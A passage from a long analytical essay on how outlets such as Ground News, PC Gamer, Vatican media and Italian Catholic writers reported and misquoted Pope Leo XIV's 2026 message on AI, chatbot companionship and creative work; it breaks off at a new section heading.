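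IBTimes UK and Dunya News probably shared a source. Both quote Leo on the difficulty of telling human beings from bots, and both end the quotation at "bots", omitting the "virtual influencers" at the end of his sentence. Both also present the message as issued or spoken on World Communications Day itself. The source could have been the Daily Mail or another British report, but neither article names one.

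Glaze's *Pope Leo XIV warns AI chatbots & virtual influencers threaten to replace real relationships* (2026), published on 26 January by the entertainment and gaming site Dexerto, did not present the message as a warning about AI girlfriends. Its headline referred to relationships in general, and Glaze called the message a "lengthy essay", so readers could at least tell that it was a written text.

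### One headline over eight articles

The shortest version of the story, "Pope Leo XIV urges men not to fall for AI 'girlfriends'", reached readers through Ground News. This news aggregator groups different outlets' articles about the same event under one headline and shows how many of the outlets lean left or right politically.

The smallest version of Ground News' group of articles about the pope had four articles and used OutKick's headline, *The Pope Says You Should Stop Talking To Your AI Girlfriend*. By the time the group had grown to seven, the headline was *Pope Leo XIV urges men not to fall for AI 'girlfriends'*. The additions included an article from PC Gamer, a computer games magazine, that was mainly a complaint about "AI slop". Ground News then added an eighth article and kept the headline. This version included a column by Father Thomas Dailey, an American priest, on how the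 message fits the central concerns of Leo's papacy.

It is unclear which outlet wrote the "urges men" headline, as none of the articles that Ground News summarizes under it is identified as its source. The Dunya News article has the closest wording. It begins by saying that the pope "warned men not to fall for" chatbot girlfriends, but its headline is different. The message itself contains no evidence for the "urges men" claim.

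The grouping made the girlfriend story look better supported than it was. A reader who saw the headline above "8 Articles" could easily conclude that eight outlets had reported the pope's appeal to men. But the Catholic News Service report, one of the eight, barely touches on affectionate chatbots and never mentions girlfriends. Dailey and PC Gamer also wrote about other subjects.

Ground News' political bias rating did not help readers judge the headline's accuracy. The outlets in the four-article group all leaned right, while those in the larger groups were half right-leaning and half centrist. The headline became less accurate as the groups appeared more balanced. Ground News also rates factuality, but readers could see that rating only with a paid subscription.

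The false quotation also spread separately from the Daily Mail's article, so correcting that article would not have been enough to stop the error. The seven-article version of the group includes a piece on the "Love Bot" crisis from Charisma, an American Christian magazine. According to the summary on Ground News, Charisma cited The Hill, a Washington news outlet, for the pope's warning and also presented the Vatican News headline as something "Leo said".

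### The study of loneliness and ChatGPT

The Daily Mail supported its story with a study of about 980 ChatGPT users that linked heavy use to loneliness. This matches *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

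The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, which had been instructed to be more emotionally expressive. They also randomly assigned each participant to discuss personal topics (such as what the participant was most grateful for), impersonal topics or anything the participant liked.

At the end of the study, the people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers accounted for how lonely each person had been at the start, so differences in initial loneliness alone don't explain the finding.

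But the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot version and the conversation topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers warn that holidays or the change of season could explain the drop.

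The random assignment gives better evidence about the design of chatbots, which is closer to what Leo was writing about. The engaging voice was a mild version of what his Italian text describes as a chatbot *made* affectionate. People talked to it for about six minutes a day on average, and used the text version for a little over four. At equal amounts of use, they were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text users, but these advantages faded with longer daily use. This comparison needs some caution because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the version of the chatbot itself affected. The results give some support to Leo's worry that such chatbots hold people's attention, but they don't show that a warmer chatbot is always worse for its users.

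The study also has little to do with AI girlfriends. Slightly more than half of the participants were women, the average age was about 40, and more than half were married or in a relationship. Most had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika or Character.AI. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The study is therefore weak support for a headline about young men in love, though it is still relevant to the pope's message, which is about chatbots in general.

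### Is it mainly men who have AI partners?

Romantic use of chatbots is common enough to warrant a pope's concern. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. In a 2025 survey, about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had one themselves is probably much lower. Both figures combine the sexes, so they don't show whether men do this more than women.

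Other research shows that many women have AI partners. Chen and Hiniker interviewed eight men and eight women who had had an AI partner when they were between 18 and 25. In the interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), at least five participants who go by "she" described an AI partner as a lover. One of them, a ChatGPT user aged between 18 and 24, also called hers a soulmate, an encyclopedia and a therapist.

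Headlines about "AI girlfriends" also leave out AI boyfriends, which have their own Reddit community, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a computational analysis of the community's posts, found that ChatGPT was the most common companion, at 36.7%, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Many members had thus formed a relationship with a general-purpose chatbot, which fits Leo's broad wording better than the phrase "AI girlfriends", which suggests a special kind of app.

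These samples are not representative. Chen and Hiniker recruited for diversity, and a forum about AI boyfriends attracts people who have one. The samples can't show which sex uses AI partners more, and it may be men. But they do show that a warning addressed only to men would miss a large part of its audience.

### How far the message supports a romantic reading

Applying the message to AI girlfriends is reasonable. Leo objects to chatbots that imitate feelings, simulate a relationship and are always available, and all of this is true of romantic chatbots. Love for a chatbot is surely among the emotional attachments he wants regulation to prevent. An article that began "The pope's warning about affectionate chatbots would apply to AI girlfriends" would have been accurate.

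Catholic publications made the same connection. In the Catholic Herald's *Can my son date an AI chatbot?* (2026), a reader asked about their son, who was in his late twenties, had broken up with his girlfriend and was now "dating" an AI character. The chaplain who replied was sure that the faith was relevant. In June, Brennan's *AI 'partners' are perfect. That's not what God intended for us* (2026) applied Leo's encyclical to young people's relationships with AI.

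Leo came closer to the subject of AI girlfriends in that encyclical, where he wrote that a chatbot can offer words of "friendship and even love" and create "the illusion of a relationship", according to WNYC's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity*. This supports the romantic reading as an account of his wider concerns, but the encyclical came four months after the headlines, so it can't have been their source.

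In the January message, Leo names friendship as the human bond. AI simulates "empathy and friendship", people treat it as an all-knowing "friend", and without others there can be no "relationships or friendships". When he writes about love, he means God's love, the love through which people live out their humanity, and the love missing from machine-made works. Near the end of the message, he says that deepfakes violate people's "privacy and intimacy", using "intimacy" for private life in general. The phrase "sphere of intimacy" can be read the same way, though it may sound romantic in English. His description fits a widow who confides in a chatbot every evening, or a child who treats one as a best friend, just as well as it fits a man with an AI girlfriend.

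There is some evidence for the harm he describes. Several of the young people whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said their AI relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit and left them less interested in romance with people, which is close to Leo's fear of losing the chance to encounter others. Participants also reported better wellbeing, new social skills and more confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. The study can't show how often either outcome occurs, because it relies on 16 people describing their own lives, but it suggests that an AI partner doesn't always close people off from others.

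The articles with girlfriend headlines are more misleading about who should act. OutKick, Dunya News and IBTimes UK all leave out Leo's request for regulation. Dunya News ends with the late Pope Francis's call for more regulation of AI but doesn't mention that Leo had just made his own. Readers learn that the pope wants men, or the lonely, to behave differently, but not that he also wants action from the people who make and regulate the chatbots.

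## PC Gamer and the reading of the message as an attack on AI slop

By about 30 January 2026, another version of the story was circulating, in which the pope had joined artists and gamers in their fight against machine-made culture. It came from PC Gamer, the computer games magazine whose article Ground News had grouped under the "girlfriends" headline. Joshua Wolens's article, *Pope Leo XIV brings not peace but a sword to AI oligarchs*, quoted the official English translation accurately and at length. But the headline described the pope as confronting "a slop-mad world", and Leo never used the word "slop".

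### Where "slop" came from

The English word "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, then food waste for pigs, then rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). People seem to have first applied it to AI output in reaction to the image generators of 2022, as The Star (2024) reported. In *Word*, a post to a mailing list on American English, O'Toole (2024) cited a January 2024 example from Rolling Stone.

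The term became popular that May, when a poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" compared it to "spam", the word for unwanted email. Willison (2024) spread the idea among software developers in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. Willison, who uses language models himself, wrote that not all AI-generated content is slop. He reserved the word for material that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists.

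Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year in November 2025, and Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December. Merriam-Webster's definition includes the phrase "low quality".

Many people now use "slop" more loosely. Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) notes that it has become shorthand for any AI-generated content, and Scientific American objects that such blanket dismissal misses the few works worth keeping. Foley (2026) reported in June, in *"AI slop" has become a harmful insult hurled around with no evidence*, that game developers had complained about it too. The loose sense is a problem in a headline about the pope, because readers who understand the word that way will think he rejects everything made with AI.

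### Game developers and generative AI

PC Gamer's readers had a particular reason to care about the message. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, can do some of the work of the artists, writers and programmers who make games. GDC, which runs a large yearly conference for game developers, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the industry and published the results on 29 January, at about the same time as Wolens's article (GDC, 2026).

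In the survey, 52% of respondents thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, and 7% thought the effect was positive. The negative share was 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that, although the full report, GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), warns that changes to the survey make such comparisons difficult. Visual and technical artists were the most negative, at 64%.

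Of the people in the industry who were surveyed, 36% used the tools in their jobs anyway, mostly for research and brainstorming. Wccftech quoted a developer in Ukraine who wrote "AI is theft" and then admitted to using it for fear of being fired. More than a quarter of those surveyed had lost a job in the previous two years. Leo wrote that much of the "human creative industry" was at risk of being dismantled, which many people in the industry already feared.

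### What Wolens wrote

The headline adapts a saying of Jesus in Matthew's Gospel. The line below it, "Never thought I'd die fighting side-by-side with the Pope", adapts what a dwarf in the *Lord of the Rings* films says to an elf, a member of a people he distrusts. The line suits the article because Wolens praises Leo despite being an outsider who sees "many possible qualms" about the Catholic Church.

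Wolens starts with human relationships. He calls AI "relationship methadone" and thinks the pope has "hit the nail on the head" about how it isolates people. He then quotes Leo's whole paragraph on creative work, including the phrase "unthought thoughts", and adds, "Give this man a PC Gamer column immediately." He argues that someone who plays an AI-made game is not engaging with another human mind, and he compares the experience to sucking on a long and dirty hose. That comparison is the closest he comes to calling AI work "slop", a word that appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written.

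The headline is also more combative than the article. Wolens quotes Leo's call to guide innovation instead of stopping it, and his hope that people can make AI tools their allies. He also gets the date of World Communications Day right, unlike OutKick and others. He jokes that Leo's grim outlook came "ex cathedra", the term for a pope's rare infallible definitions, although a World Communications Day message ranks near the bottom in authority among papal statements.

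The article offers less support for the phrase "AI oligarchs" in its headline. The best evidence for it is Leo's objection to "oligopolistic control" by a handful of companies, which Wolens leaves out. He also omits Leo's requests for labels on AI content and protection of authorship, probably the two remedies most useful in practice to people who make games.

Wolens ends by saying that Leo's remedies "would take a miracle". He doesn't explain why, but his colleague Rich Stanton had given a reason in *Catholic church calls for a global AI regulatory framework*, a PC Gamer article about a Vatican seminar in October 2025. Stanton doubted that asking people who want to get even richer to share the benefits of AI would achieve much, and had more hope for an enforceable global framework. His objection partly applies to the January message, in which Leo mostly appeals to the consciences of company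 leaders and says little about enforcement.

### Bad art and unthought thoughts

The paragraph on creative work that Wolens quotes has 77 words, about 4% of the official English text. The next paragraph completes the argument, and together the two make up about 9%. Wolens quotes nothing from the second, so his readers miss the religious part.

In that paragraph Leo XIV writes that the question is not what machines will be able to do, but what people can achieve by growing "in humanity and knowledge". He adds that the talents people would bury by surrendering their imagination are there to help them grow "in relation to God and others". In the parable, a servant buries the money his master left with him and later returns all of it, but the master condemns him for doing nothing with it. For Leo, then, someone who stops creating has done something wrong even if the audience is happy with what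 the machine produces. Wolens writes about the audience and doesn't mention a duty to use one's gifts.

Merriam-Webster defines "slop" as "low quality" content, so excellent AI music wouldn't qualify. Leo's objection would still apply to it, because he complains that nobody thought the thoughts in machine-made works or made them with love. He doesn't call the works ugly or dull. His complaint is therefore closer to Willison's description of slop as "mindlessly generated".

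It is also close to what Wolens argues in the body of the article, where he says he misses "another human mind, face, or voice". He notes in passing that for the pope, removing the human from art also removes the divine. He quotes the official "without ownership", but his explanation is closer to the Italian "without authorship".

A later dispute in the games industry shows how the two objections differ in practice. In December 2026, Lane (2026) reported in *Crusader Kings 3 game director admits to using AI in writing* that the director had used AI in writing the strategy game's latest expansion. The director said the bigger problem was that he had not let anyone check the results, and conceded that some of the writing was well below the studio's standards. A good editor could have fixed that, but editing alone would not satisfy Leo if the director had also left the imagining to the machine.

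Leo and the developers also object to different things about training. "AI is theft" is a complaint that companies take people's work. In this passage, Leo objects that great works are "reduced" to raw material, an objection that would apply just as much to Bach, whose music is long out of copyright.

Catholics also disagree about AI in creative work. In a post written before the message, the Catholic game developer who runs the blog Wolfshead Online doubts the pope's approach and calls AI "a godsend" for small studios. He was using it to make a Catholic board game that would once have required expensive artists. He could find some support in Leo's phrase "wise use of the powerful tools at our service", but the artists he might otherwise have hired could cite Leo's sentence about dismantling the creative industry. Leo does not specify how much people can rely on AI before they surrender to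 it.

Leo said more about the value of art in his encyclical of May 2026. He wrote that some works had become almost prophetic, among them Picasso's *Guernica* "as a denunciation of dehumanization", according to The Art Newspaper (2026). An essay in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, argues that he had moved from asking whether machines can make art to asking what art preserves that a machine can never possess.

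On 2 October Leo returned to the subject in an address to artists and curators, *To the Artists participating in the Meeting promoted by the Dicastery* (Leo XIV, 2026). *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that he told them algorithms lack the human spark, whereas "authentic culture and art preserve this spark". The headline of *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"* (Scribner, 2026) describes him as calling for an alliance of Church and artists "against AI", though the report quotes Leo giving a milder purpose, "to safeguard our humanity".

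### The magazine's other stories about the pope

PC Gamer had followed Leo since his election, beginning with *The new Pope picked his name for 'the defense of human dignity'*. Its collection of stories about him, *The Pope*, also includes one about his being given a Pokémon card. Its writers often mention that they don't share his faith. Jess Kinghorn wrote, "definitely not looking to convert, but I'm listening", and Stanton wrote that the pope made him think of converting. In *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel*, Fauria (2026) reported for the Associated Press that other non-religious readers were just as enthusiastic about the encyclical.

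Stanton's remark comes from *Pope Leo's on the warpath about AI again*, a February 2026 PC Gamer article about homilies, the sermons priests give at Mass. Leo had privately answered questions from priests of the Diocese of Rome, and one of them told EWTN News that the pope "invited us to use our brains more and not artificial intelligence" when preparing homilies, because he saw and heard that priests were doing the opposite.

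The story relies on one priest's paraphrase, from memory, of what Leo said in a private conversation. Stanton's headline describes the invitation as "telling off priests", and his article changes the paraphrase to "use your brains more" and puts it in quotation marks, as if those were Leo's exact words. The priest also reported advice to know the local community well and to pray more, which Stanton quotes but leaves out of the headline.

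If the account is right, Leo was holding his own clergy to the standard of the January message. A homily that a priest has not thought through is an "unthought thought", and it can draw on knowledge of the parishioners only if the priest supplies it.

In May, PC Gamer used "slop", a word from its January headline, in its account of what the pope had said. In *Technology is never neutral* (2026), a report on the encyclical, Kinghorn wrote that Leo had said in January that "AI-generated slop" risked dismantling human creative industries. She did not put "slop" in quotation marks, but the rest of her sentence quotes him directly, so readers could easily assume that the word was his too. The word also narrows his point, which applies to good AI-made works as well as bad ones.

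### Readers on Lemmy

Wolens's article also found readers on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums similar to Reddit. The user chobeat posted *Pope Leo XIV brings not peace but a sword to AI oligarchs* to a large technology forum on the network on about 30 January. The post drew 80 comments and a score of about 590. The commenters are not typical of the public, or even of PC Gamer's readers, but their discussion suggests which parts of the message reached people who would probably never read a papal document.

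Users responded best to the phrase about "unthought thoughts". One wrote that the pope "was cooking with that line", slang for doing something very well. Another was considering "unthought thought" as a replacement for "artificial hallucination". Elsewhere on Lemmy, an atheist wrote that the phrase "resounds".

Other commenters turned Leo's criticism against the Church, which one accused of making people passive consumers of thoughts it had processed for centuries. The challenge is fair, since the Church asks people to assent to its teaching, though Leo was complaining about thoughts that nobody had thought. In several replies, commenters then moved on from AI to argue about whether the Eastern Orthodox had split from Rome or Rome from them.

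In another part of chobeat's thread, someone asked when the "Orange Catholic bible" would come out. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, this scripture forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. A second user took the question for a joke about Donald Trump and replied with a link to a patriotic American Bible. The comparison with *Dune* makes Leo seem much more radical than he is, since he wants people to use AI as a tool.

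## The Vatican newspaper and Italian Catholic responses

Italian Catholic writers could read the message in its original language, so the translation problems of the first days didn't affect them. They still disagreed about it, and one quoted sentences that Leo never wrote.

L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper, dates from 1861 and now belongs to the Dicastery for Communication, which also runs Vatican News. Avvenire is the daily newspaper of the Italian bishops' conference. Its children's supplement, Popotus, printed a separate message from Leo about chatbots and friendship, which Cardiel reported for English readers in *Pope Leo XIV warns children should not look to chatbots for friendship*.

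### Javier Cercas and King Thamus

The Vatican's media also carried a commentary on Leo's message by Javier Cercas, the Spanish author of the novel *Soldiers of Salamis*. Cercas is an atheist who travelled to Mongolia with Pope Francis in 2023 and wrote a book about it. In March 2026, Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV Calls for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retold the commentary in English, crediting Vatican News. It uses the third person, so much of the wording may not be Cercas's own. L'Osservatore Romano may have published the commentary first, since it and Vatican News often share articles, but Catholic Connect doesn't mention the newspaper.

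Cercas says he is no expert in AI, but he is struck that people make the same gloomy predictions at every major change in technology. His first example is King Thamus of Egypt, who objects to the invention of writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Thamus expects writing to "implant forgetfulness" in people's souls, because they will rely on written words and stop exercising their memory. He also thinks it will weaken the bond between teacher and student and leave people with only "the conceit of wisdom". When Gutenberg introduced printing to Europe, many feared that culture would lose its value once it was open to everyone. Television, the internet and social media provoked similar fears. Cercas replies that each change produced a different culture without destroying the old standards, since Shakespeare and Cervantes are not inferior to Homer and Virgil.

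Cercas compares AI to the printing press, which people can use to publish *Don Quixote* or *Mein Kampf*, and argues that AI's effects will depend on how individuals and governments direct it. He adds that this doesn't make technology neutral, because human beings create it and have to answer for the good or harm it does.

According to Cercas, Leo sees AI in the same way, weighing its opportunities against its dangers. For Cercas, the pope is neither "apocalyptic" nor "integrated", terms that Umberto Eco made famous in a 1964 book on mass culture. In Cercas's use, the apocalyptic believe that technology will ruin civilization, and the integrated believe that it will improve life by itself.

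The message's discussion of remedies supports this balanced reading. Leo wants people to guide innovation and to be aware of its "ambivalent nature" (*carattere ambivalente*). He also writes, in a sentence Cercas quotes, that welcoming AI's opportunities does not mean ignoring its problems. The English version in Catholic Connect lists these problems as "critical issues, complexities and risks", but the second item in the Italian is *opacità*, "opacity", which suggests that someone is hiding something.

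Leo is less balanced when he writes about the effects of AI. The two middle parts of the message are almost entirely about harm. The only practical benefit he names is that AI can help with communication tasks, and he mentions it in an "although" clause that leads to a warning about eroded abilities. Cercas is right that Leo's warning about the pillars of civilization isn't a prediction of doom, because the outcome depends on what people do, but the warning is graver than Cercas's summary suggests.

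Leo writes that human beings have always been tempted to take the fruit of knowledge without the effort of research and personal responsibility, which is close to King Thamus's complaint about the conceit of wisdom. His fear that people who rely on AI will lose some of their ability to think also resembles Thamus's fear for their memory.

The comparison with older technologies works least well for the parts of the message that are specific to AI. A printing press could copy *Don Quixote* only after Cervantes had written it, whereas Leo's "unthought thoughts" come from machines that compose text themselves. Later in the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text always gives the same answer, whatever anyone asks it. A chatbot adapts its answers to the person asking and can simulate affection, so it can pass for a friend in a way a book can't, which is what worries Leo. In Catholic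 Connect's version, Cercas doesn't discuss affectionate chatbots or, more surprisingly for a novelist, the threat to creative work.

He covers Leo's three pillars of responsibility, cooperation and education. On responsibility, he adds that citizens must hold companies, politicians and journalists to account. Leo asks everyone to "raise our voice" in defence of human beings but doesn't say to whom.

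Cercas ends by asking what kind of pope Leo will be. Nearly a year after Francis's death, he sees Leo as a successor who came to calm what Francis had stirred up, and who continues Francis's work in substance but not in style.

Noris, in *Chiesa e intelligenza artificiale*, an article for Caritas Ticino, a Catholic charity in Italian-speaking Switzerland, also finds no fear of machines in Leo's message. According to Noris, the pope fears a "sick" human way of thinking that can no longer recognize its own good. Noris thinks the trouble starts when people believe that AI thinks as they do. He likes Leo's manner, comparing him to a father lovingly showing his children how to meet a challenge, and calls the pope's approach educational. This description fits the space Leo gives to schools and AI literacy.

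### Bishop Pompili on natural intelligence

Bishop Domenico Pompili of Verona, who once ran the communications office of the Italian bishops' conference, is much less willing to say that everything depends on how people use technology. Five days after the message came out, he spoke about it to an assembly of the Comboni Missionaries, a Catholic order with roots in Verona. In the talk, *Custodire l’umano nell’era degli specchi digitali* ("Preserving the human in the age of digital mirrors"), Pompili (2026) drew three points from Leo's text. The title recalls Leo's "world of mirrors", but he doesn't return to the image in the talk itself.

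Pompili begins with the paradox that the greatest value of AI may be the light it throws, by contrast, on natural intelligence. He thinks people need the reminder because they are losing touch with physical reality. He quotes the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who writes that we no longer inhabit the earth and the sky but Google Earth and the cloud. The hand used to be the organ of work and action, and now the finger chooses from a screen. Pompili considers the freedom to choose this way an illusion, since it amounts to a consumer's choice between products and ends in surveillance.

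He then disputes the idea that life should be as free of resistance as a smartphone's surface, because he sees real experience as full of limits and contradictions. He also disagrees that people can see the world through a tablet, which he thinks shields them from the eyes and voices of others. He rejects the claim that AI performs better than the human mind, arguing that human thought is more than calculation and problem-solving because the world has to touch and move people before they can grasp it. He describes goosebumps as the first image of thought and says AI doesn't get them.

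Pompili argues that natural intelligence also has purposes, whereas a machine can make predictions but has no notion of projecting itself into the future. ChatGPT gets its aims from human beings, as writing and sharpened flints did before it. Human beings want, hope and fear, as other animals do, but they do so within a society and a history. Pompili's argument can accommodate an AI agent that books a holiday, because the traveller chose the goal it pursues. The argument is harder to defend when a system pursues something that neither its makers nor its users intended. He comes close to this problem when he asks who is responsible if an AI causes harm or kills, but he leaves the question open.

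Little of this first point comes from the pope. His message doesn't contain the phrase "natural intelligence" or mention Han or the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Nexus* Pompili cites for the term "alien intelligence". The closest passage is Leo's remark that the real question is what people can achieve, not what machines can do.

Leo also fears that people will become worse at distinguishing syntax, the arrangement of words, from semantics, their meaning. He is worried about users, because someone who gets fluent sentences from a machine all day may stop asking whether anybody meant them. The philosopher John Searle used the same distinction in 1980 to argue that a computer program can handle symbols correctly without understanding any of them. Pompili doesn't mention Leo's passage, though it would have suited his argument well.

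### Delegated thinking and neutral tools

Pompili stays closest to the message in his second point. He takes the point's heading from the World Communications Day message of two years before, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* (Francis, 2024). In it, Francis wrote that AI was radically affecting information and communication and, through them, "certain foundations of life in society". Leo's sentence about the pillars of civilization continues this thought, but he doesn't use the phrase "wisdom of the heart".

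Under this heading Pompili accurately reports Leo's warnings about AI "hallucinations", the all-knowing "friend" and the handful of companies. His emphasis differs slightly, because he names the hallucinations "but above all" the oligopoly, whereas Leo doesn't rank the two.

Pompili's own conclusion is that "we are delegating too much." He thinks that people who believe they are gaining efficiency risk losing what makes them human, including the effort of understanding and the slowness that reflection needs. Leo writes similarly about effort and time, but in his passage on social media algorithms. Pompili applies the point to AI, which is reasonable because Leo makes a similar complaint about AI in the next two paragraphs.

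Pompili then turns to the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who argued that human beings invent themselves by inventing tools. Pompili concludes that technology isn't neutral, because tools also shape the people who use them. Calling it neither good nor bad doesn't mean that everything depends on how one person uses it at a given moment.

Cercas also denies that technology is neutral, but only in the weaker sense that people made it and so are responsible for it. In his example of the printing press, the choice between printing *Don Quixote* and *Mein Kampf* is entirely the printer's. On Pompili's view, living with printed books has already changed how the printer thinks, and so which choices seem natural.

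The message supports Pompili more than Cercas on this point. Leo holds designers partly responsible for engagement algorithms, biased models and, in the Italian version, affectionate chatbots. A well-meaning user can't undo the designers' decisions. But Leo does not go as far as Stiegler. He wants people to treat AI systems as tools, which assumes that people can still decide what the tools are for.

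Pompili assumes this too when he says that machines get their purposes from people. He doesn't explain how this fits with his claim that tools form human beings. If tools also form what people want, some of the purposes people give to machines will have come from earlier machines.

Pompili advises a certain kind of silence. He quotes Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian whom the Nazis executed in 1945, on its power to clarify and to concentrate the mind on what is essential. He contrasts this with the silence of people who close their eyes and hand over their inner independence. He concedes that most of us know little about the digital world, and he worries that fear will overcome reflection. None of this is in the message, whose only passage on silence is a warning that people who leave their imagination to machines silence their own voice.

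### The open web and the oligopoly

The bishop's third point is political. In August 2010 the American technology magazine Wired announced on its cover that the web was dead. Its editor, Chris Anderson, expected people to stop browsing freely and instead use "semi-closed platforms" such as social networks and their mobile apps. Pompili thinks that Wired exaggerated but was right that the big technology companies would divide the web among themselves. Commercial control of the internet and its data then grew, as did government interference and disinformation.

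Pompili cites as examples Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over the use of Facebook data to influence voters, and the row of technology executives "in jacket and tie" at Donald Trump's second inauguration. Pompili believes technology's power is still "libertarian" but no longer "democratic", and that defending the open web means defending free speech.

In his message, Leo worries about oligopoly and mentions bots that influence public debate and technology that damages the political fabric of society. Pompili adds the history of the web and the examples from American politics. Leo names no company or politician. He writes about control of algorithms and AI systems, whereas Pompili mainly describes the platforms that closed off the web. The two groups of companies overlap but aren't identical, and a new AI company could weaken the old platforms while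 increasing the concentration of control that worries Leo.

Pompili's mention of the inauguration makes the complaint more concrete than Leo's version, but also easier to dismiss as partisan. Leo has good reason to avoid that because he wants technology companies and governments to cooperate.

Pompili leaves out most of what Leo wants done. He doesn't mention regulation, the labelling of AI content or AI literacy, and he never lists Leo's three pillars. He also omits affectionate chatbots and the creative industries. Someone who knew the message only from this talk could conclude that the pope had described a serious problem and expected people to solve it just by thinking.

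### Love and loneliness in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana

Ciacci's article of 27 January for La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, a conservative Italian online daily, is mainly about the affectionate chatbots. He argues that people exist for communion with others and cannot live without love, closely following a line in *Redemptor Hominis*, John Paul II's first encyclical, from 1979. AI, he writes, offers company without conflict, understanding without effort and love without sacrifice. A teenager who gets used to this will believe that an ideal relationship never contradicts or disappoints anyone, and will not learn to handle conflict or to forgive, according to Ciacci.

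Ciacci then turns to theology. He argues that God, as a Trinity, is himself a relationship, and that people bear God's image. Loneliness is therefore a wound to their vocation as well as a psychological problem. He compares chatbots to the idols in the Bible, which make their worshippers resemble them. He wants parents to teach their children the effort of real encounters, and he concludes that the only true answer to loneliness is Christ and the Church.

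His evidence about young people is thin. He calls the Brookings Institution's figures on loneliness alarming but doesn't quote them, and he mentions Japanese teenagers who prefer virtual partners without naming a source.

Parts of this reading fit the message. Ciacci's description of AI as a sophisticated mirror is close to Leo's "world of mirrors", and both writers value other people because they are different from us. But Ciacci says that an authentic relationship requires "openness to life", a phrase Catholics normally use for a married couple's willingness to have children. That would rule out friendship, the human bond Leo names.

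Ciacci's quotations are a more serious problem. The Vatican's Italian text does not contain *solitudine* ("loneliness") or any form of *autentico* ("authentic"). *Amore* ("love") appears four times outside the footnote, but not in the passages on chatbots. The table compares the phrases Ciacci puts in quotation marks with the closest wording in the original.

| Quoted by Ciacci as Leo's words | Closest wording in the Italian original |
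|---|---|
| "dimensioni essenziali della comunicazione umana" (essential dimensions of human communication) | "il livello più profondo della comunicazione" (the deepest level of communication) |
| "intimità digitale che erode la capacità umana di amore autentico" (digital intimacy that erodes the human capacity for authentic love) | "erodere le nostre capacità cognitive, emotive e comunicative" (erode our cognitive, emotional and communicative abilities) |
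| "erosione della capacità di amore autentico" (erosion of the capacity for authentic love) | The same passage; the noun "erosione" does not occur |
| "preservare voci e volti umani" (preserve human voices and faces) | "Custodire voci e volti umani", the title |

The first phrase almost certainly comes from the English Vatican News summary, to which Ciacci links. The statement there that AI systems "risk altering essential dimensions of human communication" is in the summary's own words, without quotation marks. Ciacci translated the phrase into Italian and presented it as the pope's. He also dropped "risk", so in his version AI is already altering those dimensions. The Daily Mail made a similar mistake with the headline of the same summary.

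The source of the phrases about digital intimacy and authentic love is unclear, as neither is in the summary. Leo does write about "intimacy", but never calls it digital. He uses "erode" once, in his warning about letting AI do one's thinking. He includes emotional abilities among those at risk, which is the closest he comes to what Ciacci attributes to him. The false quotation turns a warning about lazy thinking into one about love, and supplies the words "authentic love" in the article's headline.

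Ciacci quotes what seems to be the same remark in two different wordings, so a careful reader might have noticed a problem even without the original. He also adds "in the age of artificial intelligence" to the message's title. The article also appears on the newspaper's sister site, the New Daily Compass, with the same quotations.

These mistakes were easy to avoid because the Italian original had been public for three days. Leo wrote that unless people accept others who are different from them, there can be "neither relationship nor friendship." That sentence would have supported Ciacci's argument better than anything he quoted.

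The Italian Catholic news agency SIR had already included that sentence in its release-day report. *The challenge posed by artificial intelligence is not technological, but anthropological* opens with "Face and voice are sacred", which SIR calls the heart of the message, and then follows Leo's text part by part, mostly in his own words. The quotations are close to the Italian, with small slips. In the English version, for example, Leo rejects the pursuit of engagement "at any cost", where the Italian has engagement "of any kind" (*un coinvolgimento qualsiasi*). The phrase "at any cost" does appear in the same paragraph, but about algorithms that fight for attention.

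SIR's account is much fuller than Ciacci's or Pompili's, covering thinking, creative work, chatbots, bias, the oligopoly and education. But about lawmakers, the agency says only that they must ensure respect for human dignity. It leaves out Leo's statement that regulation can protect people from attachment to chatbots, as does Ciacci, whose whole article is about that attachment.

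## Catholic commentators in the English-speaking world

English-speaking Catholic columnists mostly agreed with Leo and asked what their readers should do. Their main worries ranged from lazy thinking to silence about injustice. Like Bishop Pompili in Verona, they tended not to discuss what the pope wanted from lawmakers. The sharpest dispute, over whether Catholics should talk to chatbots at all, began before the message came out.

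### Father Dailey's two disorders

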